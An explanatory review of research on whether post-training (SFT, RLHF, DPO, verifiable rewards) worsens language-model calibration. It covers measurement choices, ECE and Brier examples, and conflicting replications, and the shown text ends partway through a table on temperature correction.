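# Does post-training really make language models miscalibrated? Measurement artifacts and conflicting replications

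## Calibration, and how a tuned model is compared with its base model

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same test to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and when that piece is an answer, its probability can serve as a measure of the model's confidence.

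Many studies report that language models become overconfident during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Other studies, which ask the questions or score the answers differently, find that calibration worsens less, stays the same, or improves.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong. A model can also become more accurate but less well calibrated if its confidence rises faster than its accuracy.

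### Base models and tuned models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Post-training is all the training that follows. It produces a tuned model, whose name usually includes "instruct" or "chat".

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how a base model and a tuned model complete the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, the tuned model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both outputs contain the right fact, and they differ mostly in how they present it.

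Four methods of post-training come up again and again in the calibration literature:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers to instructions, token by token.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects people's preferences between answers, trains a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well.
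- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preferences but skips the second model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a reward when a program can confirm the answer, as with the final number in a mathematics problem.

Developers normally apply several post-training methods in sequence, so comparing a released base model with its tuned version shows the combined effect of everything the developer did in between. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses released pairs, including Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B with its instruct version. It also compares the Llama base model with versions of it after SFT, after DPO and after GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. This comes closer to separating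 one method's effect from another's.

### Putting a number on miscalibration

Current definitions of calibration come mostly from work on image classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, its answers at that level are right with probability *p*. For example, of 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence, 80 should be right. They showed that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much too confident, while the old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

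Nobody can check this at every value of *p* with a finite set of answers. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

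Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins, and |*B*ₘ| the number of answers in bin *m*; acc and conf are the share of right answers and the mean confidence in that bin. A perfect score is zero. The table below gives an example with ten invented answers. Its last column is for a different measure, explained after ECE.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
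| 1 | 0.35 | wrong | 0.1225 |
| 2 | 0.45 | right | 0.3025 |
| 3 | 0.70 | right | 0.0900 |
| 4 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.6400 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.0100 |
| 6 | 0.90 | right | 0.0100 |
| 7 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 9 | 1.00 | right | 0.0000 |
| 10 | 1.00 | wrong | 1.0000 |

Take two bins, one for confidences up to 0.5 and one for everything above.

- The lower bin holds answers 1 and 2. Mean confidence is 0.40, accuracy is 1/2 = 0.50, and the gap is 0.10.
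- The upper bin holds answers 3 to 10. Mean confidence is 0.90, accuracy is 6/8 = 0.75, and the gap is 0.15.

So ECE = (2/10 × 0.10) + (8/10 × 0.15) = 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14. Over all ten answers, mean confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.70, a difference of 0.10. ECE is higher because the model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper bin, and the formula takes absolute values, so the two errors don't cancel.

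A reliability diagram plots the same bins with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its bins lie on the diagonal. Here the bin at (0.90, 0.75) is below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident in that bin, and the bin at (0.40, 0.50) is above it, which means the model is underconfident there.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plots the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4's average confidence was 0.96, its answers were right 93% of the time, so the point lies just under the line. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) caution in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that such plots do not show how many answers each bin holds,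 so a bin with very few can mislead. In the worked example, the point based on two answers looks as reliable as the one based on eight.

The other common measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 2.18, which gives a Brier score of 0.218. Nearly half of the total comes from answer 10, which was wrong at full confidence. Predicting 0.5 every time would score 0.25. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can change when calibration does not. Its advantage, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, is that only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimise it.

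### The standard test, one question at a time

Most comparisons of base and tuned models use MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered the questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. They also set the procedure that most later work follows or adapts.

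The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about the subject, followed by zero to five solved examples, the question with its lettered options, and "Answer:". One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and its options are 75 (A), 76 (B), 22 (C) and 23 (D), of which B is correct.

The researcher reads the probability of each letter as the next token, without the model having to write anything. Suppose these are 0.18 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.01 for C and 0.01 for D. The remaining 0.20 is spread over other possible tokens, such as a line break or the beginning of a sentence. B has the highest probability, so it counts as the model's answer, and it is correct.

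But the same model output gives two possible values for its confidence in B. The raw letter probability is 0.60, B's share of the probability across all possible next tokens. The normalised letter probability is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, B's share of the probability on the four valid letters. Repeating the procedure over thousands of questions gives the confidences and outcomes needed to compute ECE.

A model can be very confident in a wrong answer. Hendrycks and colleagues found an example in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with no post-training. On a question about how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, and 23 is the number of pairs.

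Tuned models can report confidence even closer to 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini, a tuned OpenAI model, had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0, based on its letter probabilities, on 45.7% of MMLU questions. The larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. There are no matching figures for the base models, so these percentages don't show what tuning changed.

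### The GPT-4 figure

The best-known result of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). One figure shows reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training, on a subset of MMLU. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal, and its ECE is 0.007. After post-training, the points are visibly off the diagonal and the ECE is 0.074, roughly ten times as high. In the caption, OpenAI attributes the worse calibration to post-training.

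A loss of accuracy is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also gave both versions the multiple-choice parts of a range of human exams, and on average they did equally well. These were not the MMLU questions in the figure, so the two results are not perfectly comparable, but they suggest that RLHF left the model's knowledge roughly the same and changed the probabilities it assigned to answers.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already reported a similar result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters from the AI company Anthropic. Their large base models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. In what they describe as a quick experiment, RLHF versions of the same models looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting a single number, the temperature, largely corrected this.

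Not every base model is well calibrated, though. GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points on some MMLU subjects when the prompt contained no solved examples.

OpenAI said it used RLHF to tune GPT-4 but withheld the training details, so readers cannot tell which part of the process changed its ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They nevertheless treat it as settled that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, and the source they cite is the GPT-4 report.

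### What every comparison has to decide

Before producing two ECE values like OpenAI's, a researcher has to settle at least six things:

- Prompt: how to word the instruction, and whether to demand a single letter in reply.
- Chat template: whether to enter the question as plain text or inside the special markers that divide a prompt into user and assistant turns.
- Solved examples: whether to include none (zero-shot) or several (few-shot), and which ones.
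- Scoring: whether to use raw or normalised letter probabilities, and which tokens count as the letter.
- Source of confidence: whether to read letter probabilities, ask the model to write out a probability (stated confidence), or sample several answers and count how many agree in meaning (sampled confidence).
- Metric: whether to report ECE or the Brier score, with what bins, and over which answers.

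Top-answer ECE uses only the chosen letter, so the question about the list of numbers would contribute one entry, B at 0.75. All-option ECE would add three more entries, for the wrong options with their low probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration charts from all the options but compute ECE on the top answer, which they note makes the ECE larger. The GPT-4 diagrams bin the probabilities of all four letters. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports top-answer ECE and a class-wise version, which checks the probabilities for each option separately. An ECE of 0.074 in one study may therefore reflect better or worse calibration than the same number in another.

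The source of confidence matters just as much. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the other way round. People who use a chatbot normally see only the text, so the calibration of its token probabilities may not affect them either way.

No choice of prompt and template makes the comparison fully fair. Giving both models the same plain-text prompt keeps the input constant, but it takes the tuned model out of the chat format it was trained in. Giving each model the format that suits it avoids this problem, but the input then changes along with the model, so a difference in ECE could come from either.

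GPT-4's ECE rose by 0.067 between the first diagram and the second. An increase like that could come from the model, the choices on this list, or both. If it largely disappears under another reasonable prompt or scoring rule, it is weak evidence of how post-training changed the model's uncertainty. If it persists under every reasonable prompt and scoring rule, developers who want usable confidence estimates from a tuned model have to change the training or correct the probabilities afterwards.

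## The case that post-training damages the model's own uncertainty

Many researchers read OpenAI's GPT-4 result as evidence that post-training destroys some of the information a base model's probabilities carry about how likely its answers are to be right. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) counts this loss as part of the "alignment tax", the abilities a model loses when developers make it more helpful and safe. The paper suggests that the loss is an inherent side effect of current tuning methods.

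Anyone who holds this view has to explain why base models would be calibrated at all, since nobody trains them to report how sure they are. A group at Apple has given the most detailed explanation.

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses sampled confidence, which is the share of a model's replies that give its most common answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of France 50 times. If 35 replies say Paris, whether worded "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the other 15 say Rome or Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 35/50 = 0.70.

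Now take an overconfident model. On questions where its top answer makes up 70% of the replies, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Pre-training uses log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. This model could lower its loss without learning a single new fact. It would only have to make every wording of its top answer less likely on questions of this kind. If it multiplies those probabilities by 0.643, the top answer's share drops from 0.70 to 0.45, the other answers keep 0.30, and after rescaling the confidence is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. More generally, moving the confidence from 0.70 to *q* changes the average loss by

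$$\Delta(q) = -0.6\,\ln\frac{q}{0.7} \;-\; 0.4\,\ln\frac{1-q}{0.3}$$

This is lowest at *q* = 0.6, which is exactly the model's accuracy, and the saving there is about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training should not leave such easy gains unused. Their argument has three parts, and only one of them has a full proof:

- A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any way of grouping replies into answers. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated when there is little left to save.
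- Pre-training finds every saving that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption. Nakkiran and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that supports a weaker version of it, and they consider it plausible because it does not require the model to be the best possible predictor, only to have no simple improvements left.
- The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall it has to change its first token, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small added circuit could do this if the model already had a running estimate of where its reply was heading. They do not prove that training would find the circuit.

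Strictly, the argument covers only the model's training data, so the test questions must also resemble that data. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pre-training data are broad enough to include material like their test sets. They would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

Image classifiers also usually train on log loss, yet Guo and colleagues found a modern one badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when developers stop training. Classifier developers watch the error rate and often keep training after the loss on new data has started to rise, whereas developers pre-training language models watch the loss and stop before it rises.

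The third part of the argument implies that calibration should fail even in a base model when it reasons step by step through a hard mathematics problem, because it usually cannot predict its final answer at the outset. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Given only the question, the add-on had to predict the spread of final answers the model gave over 50 attempts, whether or not those answers were correct. Where the add-on succeeded, the underlying model was well calibrated. The add-on did worst, and calibration error was high, when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

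### What rewards and preferences change

Log loss has the property described earlier for the Brier score: only the true probabilities minimise it. A reward for correct answers does not have this property. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and on questions of a certain kind the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model gives the first answer with probability *q*, its expected reward is

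$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

which is highest at *q* = 1. The best policy is to give the first answer every time. All 50 samples then agree, so sampled confidence is 1.00, while accuracy is still 0.60. On the same questions, log loss would have held the confidence at 0.60.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, make this criticism of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extend the point to benchmarks. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who tune for benchmark scores end up rewarding guesses.

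Supervised fine-tuning normally keeps log loss and changes only the training text, so the theory allows a model to stay calibrated through it, at least on questions like those in the tuning data. For RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, Nakkiran and colleagues say only that they have no reason to expect calibration. Their theory does not rule it out, so a well-calibrated model tuned by one of these methods would not refute the theory.

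### The test with sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues then ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions:

- GSM8K, grade-school mathematics word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models

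The researchers asked base and tuned models to answer in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets only, after step-by-step reasoning. Every prompt contained five solved examples in the desired style. For each question they drew 50 replies at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They extracted the final answer from most of the mathematics replies by simple text matching. For all other replies they used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to extract the answers and, for the factual questions, to group those with the same meaning. They measured calibration error with a smoothed form of ECE that behaves much like ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

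Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were the only reliably calibrated group. Almost all of them were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the differences can be and where the pattern does not hold.

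| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, step by step | Tuned, short answer | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The tuned short-answer figures are so high that they probably overstate what tuning did to the models' uncertainty. An error of 0.95 means that nearly all 50 replies agreed and that nearly all the agreed answers were wrong. For models of this quality, a fault in extracting the answers seems more likely. Nakkiran and colleagues noticed that some models, especially Qwen ones, reasoned at length even when told to reply briefly, so they discarded replies with more than 15 characters before the first line break. A long reply with a short first line would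 have passed this filter, and the software could have counted that line as the answer.

In the step-by-step columns, by contrast, the error is lower after tuning in all three models. Base models that reason step by step are underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the rest scatter over different wrong ones, the right number is still the most common answer. When that happens on almost every question, accuracy is close to 1 but confidence is only 0.60. Tuning that makes the attempts agree more often would bring confidence closer to accuracy. It can also raise confidence above accuracy. On OpenMathInstruct-2 the tuned models were generally overconfident when they reasoned, though on GSM8K they stayed underconfident.

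Mistral-7B allows a comparison of tuning methods because one public version has supervised fine-tuning only and another has supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. With full-sentence answers, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the supervised version were both better calibrated. This matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from a single model lineage. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "RL instruction-tuning" systematically breaks calibration. In the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is a broader claim than the Mistral comparison supports.

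This experiment avoids the most common objection to the GPT-4 figure and others like it. On a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter B can reflect doubt about the format of the reply as well as doubt about the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues used no letters, and they counted "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They also gave tuned models the questions in each model's own chat template, with the solved examples as earlier turns, so the models did not have to work in an unfamiliar plain-text format. The inputs still differed, because the tuned models also received explicit formatting instructions. The result covers only sampled confidence and leaves open whether tuned models can state their confidence accurately when asked.

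### Multiple-choice results across model families

The largest losses come from multiple-choice tests. Hu and colleagues compared seven base models with their official tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. They put five solved examples in the prompt and otherwise followed the standard settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The last column below, added for scale, gives the ECE the tuned model would have had if it had been 100% confident in every answer.

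| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy | Tuned ECE | ECE at full confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 0.07 | 14.2% | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 0.02 | 29.8% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 0.02 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 0.06 | 28.1% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 0.04 | 32.8% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
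| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 0.06 | 43.1% | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, while ECE increased by a factor of 5 to 32. The three larger Gemma models had nearly the same ECE as a model that is always certain, so their letter probabilities were almost useless for judging which answers to trust. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with no matching gain in accuracy.

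Tuning can worsen calibration even when it improves accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, tuning raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B from 54.3% to 63.3% but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.022 to 0.325.

Hu and colleagues also mixed the weights of each base model with those of its tuned version, in varying proportions. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU-Pro, ECE rose steadily with the tuned model's share:

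| Tuned share of the mix | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 0.079 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 39.8% | 0.533 |

The mix with a 0.4 share was more accurate than either parent and had less than half the tuned model's calibration error. This makes it harder to argue that improving a model necessarily makes it overconfident. But the result does not show whether the tuned weights changed the model's uncertainty about the answer, the way it replies to multiple-choice prompts, or both, because ECE would rise as the mix moves toward the tuned model in any of these cases.

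Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report a loss in models that they tuned themselves, using supervised fine-tuning alone. They also plotted reliability diagrams on MMLU for several public base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models were visibly more overconfident, even though their developers had used different tuning data. In their own experiments they trained base models on three public instruction datasets and tested them with five solved examples in the prompt. These are the MMLU results:

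| Base model | Tuning data | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu 3 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
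| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Ordinary training sets the target probability of the next token in the example to 1. Label smoothing, as Huang and colleagues used it, lowers that target to roughly 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary. Accuracy on MMLU changed by about one percentage point at most. Since the test was the same for both versions, the difference in ECE must come from the training. But label smoothing lowers confidence regardless of what made it too high, so its success does not identify the cause.

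These results are in tension with the work of Nakkiran and colleagues, whose theory implies that log loss should preserve calibration and who found the supervised Mistral model better calibrated than the DPO one. Differences between the tuning data and the test questions may partly explain this. The theory applies only to data like the training data, and Huang and colleagues themselves attribute the loss of calibration to a failure to generalize to new data. They cite a theorem that sets an upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data. The limit rises when the model's internal features become more alike, which earlier studies had found fine-tuning can cause, but a higher limit does not necessarily mean a larger error. Another possibility is that training on a small instruction dataset continues past the point of lowest loss on new text, as often happens with image classifiers.

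### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer a more specific explanation for models tuned on human preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer *w* to answer *l*. A model that reflected this disagreement would give *w* 70% of the probability that the two answers share. RLHF and DPO tend to push the share well beyond that:

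$$\frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi(w \mid x) + \pi(l \mid x)} > P(w \text{ preferred to } l \mid x)$$

Here π(*w* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to answer *w* after prompt *x*, and the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer *w*. Researchers call it preference collapse when a model learns to put nearly all the probability on one of two replies. Xiao and colleagues propose that the model then does the same with the letters A to D on multiple-choice exams, including on questions where its choice is wrong.

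The study tested four models, three tuned with DPO and one with RLHF, on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other multiple-choice sets. It prompted each model to answer with a single letter and used normalised letter probabilities. It also tried temperature scaling, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by one fixed amount.

| Model | Tuning method | Accuracy | Top-answer ECE | After temperature scaling |
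|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | DPO | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.113 |
| Vicuna-7B | RLHF | 43.4% | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.080 |

Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature adjustment largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models, but in this study it removed 42% to 60% of the error. Further fine-tuning on 3,000 exam questions worked better, lowering ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065 with slightly higher accuracy, so even on this account the damage is largely reversible.

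The link between preference collapse and overconfidence on multiple-choice exams is still mostly an inference. The main experiments measure calibration before and after the repair, but do not test whether the models with the most severe preference collapse are also the most overconfident on exams. Preference collapse cannot explain the losses that Huang and colleagues measured, because their models had no preference tuning.

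### Tuned models that look no worse

Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration after preference tuning a universal issue, but their results cannot show how common it is, because they chose their four models partly for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, which showed "decent calibration performance" in their tests.

The size of the loss also depends heavily on the tuning data and the starting model. With the same method and test, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.113 after tuning on Alpaca and 0.038 after tuning on OpenHermes, while Gemma 2 2B stayed near 0.35 with either dataset. Post-training alone would not explain differences this large. A more defensible view is that post-training removes the pressure that kept the base model calibrated, and that what happens next depends on the recipe. This view is consistent with tuned models that stay calibrated and with the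 Qwen3 models that improved when they reasoned step by step, but not with the claim that the loss is inherent.

Llama-3.1-8B is harder to reconcile with this view, because two groups that hold it disagree about the model's calibration. Hu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.198 for the instruct version on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.320 on GPQA. Xiao and colleagues used easier questions and a prompt that required a single-letter answer, but they do not specify which release they tested. If they tested the same instruct version, the disagreement comes from the questions, the prompt or the scoring, and the same factors could explain some of the calibration loss reported for other models.

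## The case that the tests misread tuned models

In 2023, some readers of the GPT-4 figure objected that it treats two different quantities as the same. Before post-training, the probability of the letter B is a prediction about which text comes next. Afterwards, it is how often the model would reply B if asked the same question many times, and nobody trained that frequency to be a prediction. On this view, the post-trained model's ECE of 0.074 is poor evidence of how well GPT-4 can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

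### Choosing an answer and forecasting one

Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that the answer to a question is A and a 20% chance that it is B. A base model continues text, so with a suitable prompt it writes A in 80% of samples and B in 20%. Someone asking an assistant would rather get A every time or, better still, "probably A". As the earlier calculation showed, a reward for correct answers also favors answering A every time.

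In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A policy can reply "yes" with probability 1 even when "yes" has only a 0.8 chance of being correct, just as a doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis will name that diagnosis every time.

OpenAI made the figure from the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters, so it is not evidence that RLHF taught the model to exaggerate its confidence to please its raters. Some readers drew that conclusion because they thought OpenAI had asked GPT-4 how sure it was.

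The figure does allow a rough check of the policy argument. If post-training had turned GPT-4 into a pure policy, every letter would have a probability of 0 or 1. On four-option questions, a model like that with accuracy *a* has an all-option ECE of

$$\frac{1}{4}(1-a) + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1-a}{3} = \frac{1-a}{2}$$

The first term comes from the chosen letters, which have confidence 1 but are right a fraction *a* of the time. The second comes from the other three letters, which have confidence 0 although each is right (1 − *a*)/3 of the time. At 85% accuracy the result is 0.075, so if GPT-4 did about that well on these questions, its ECE matches that of a pure policy.

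But the tuned model's diagram also has points at intermediate confidence, where a pure policy would have none. They lie fairly close to the diagonal between 0.1 and 0.4 and further from it between 0.6 and 0.9, and the argument does not explain this difference. These points could be rare exceptions or a large share of the test, depending on how many answers they represent.

The argument also applies only to training with rewards or preferences so, like preference collapse, it cannot explain the results of Huang and colleagues.

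### Who loses when the probabilities stop being forecasts

The policy argument is a good reply to the claim that post-training erases a model's information about which answers are doubtful. A model that always gives the more likely answer may still have a sound estimate of how likely that answer is, and might output the estimate if prompted.

But this argument doesn't help people who use the letter probabilities as forecasts, because it concedes that they no longer are forecasts. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims and sends every claim with a confidence below 0.9 to a human. If the model is well calibrated, it sorts at least 90% of the remaining claims correctly. If it is close to a pure policy, nearly every claim clears the threshold, including the ones it gets wrong.

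A model also does not have to give up calibration to be helpful in this way. When the answer is a single letter, software can read the 80/20 split and always output the top option, A, while the 0.80 remains available to anyone who needs it. Developers could also reward the model with a scoring rule that only the true probabilities maximise, at least for yes-or-no questions. So the argument explains why common rewards lead away from calibration, but it does not show that helpfulness requires losing it.

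A tuned model's probabilities may still contain information about its uncertainty, depending on how far the training went. They would contain none if every answer had a probability of exactly 1. But many tuned models assign perhaps 0.94 to one answer and 0.999 to another, and the difference may indicate which answer is more likely to be correct.

### Correcting the probabilities with a temperature

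Temperature correction tries to recover that information with a single number, *T*. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T*, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.94 to one option and 0.02 to each of the other three, and *T* = 2.5, so 1/*T* = 0.4.

- The top option becomes 0.94^0.4 ≈ 0.976.
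- Each of the others becomes 0.02^0.4 ≈ 0.209.
- The total is 0.976 + 3 × 0.209 ≈ 1.603.
- The corrected probabilities are 0.976/1.603 ≈ 0.61 and 0.209/1.603 ≈ 0.13.

At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as *T* grows the probabilities of all four options approach 0.25. Temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Researchers usually choose *T* using questions with known answers, then measure calibration on other questions.

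In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature, *T* = 2.5, largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF version of Anthropic's models on three evaluations. They connected this with an earlier Anthropic result on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that RLHF had mostly sharpened the base model's existing probabilities. However, they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of post-training, so the 2022 result may not apply to current models.

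A successful correction of this kind is evidence that the model's more confident answers are still right more often, and that only the scale of its confidence is wrong.

A low ECE is not enough to establish this, though. The corrected confidences also have to cover a wide range and match accuracy across it. Suppose a model gives 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 on every question and is right 61% of the time. Setting *T* = 2.5 cuts its ECE from 0.33 to almost zero, but it then reports 0.61 on every question, which is as uninformative as the model that always reports 0.7. Xiao and colleagues produced a real case when they trained a model on calibration error alone. Its ECE fell to nearly zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing.

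Even then, the correction does not show why the model was overconfident, and the uncorrected probabilities were still wrong for anyone who relied on them.

### One temperature does not fit every subject

If post-training sharpened every probability by the same factor, one temperature would undo it on every task. He, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested this on Llama-2-Chat 70B, a tuned model from Meta, in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. They found that *T* = 2.5 was hard to beat as a single setting for all seven of their tasks, but the best temperature could differ greatly from task to task. Their results for individual MMLU subjects illustrate this. The last column is for their own method, explained below.

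| MMLU subject | Uncorrected ECE | ECE at *T* = 2.5 | ECE with *T* set from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Law | 0.313 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| High School Physics | 0.223 | 0.067 | 0.114 |
| Conceptual Physics | 0.188 | 0.047 | 0.091 |
| High School Psychology | 0.055 | 0.157 | 0.047 |
| Marketing | 0.065 | 0.178 | 0.038 |
| Jurisprudence | 0.072 | 0.235 | 0.150 |

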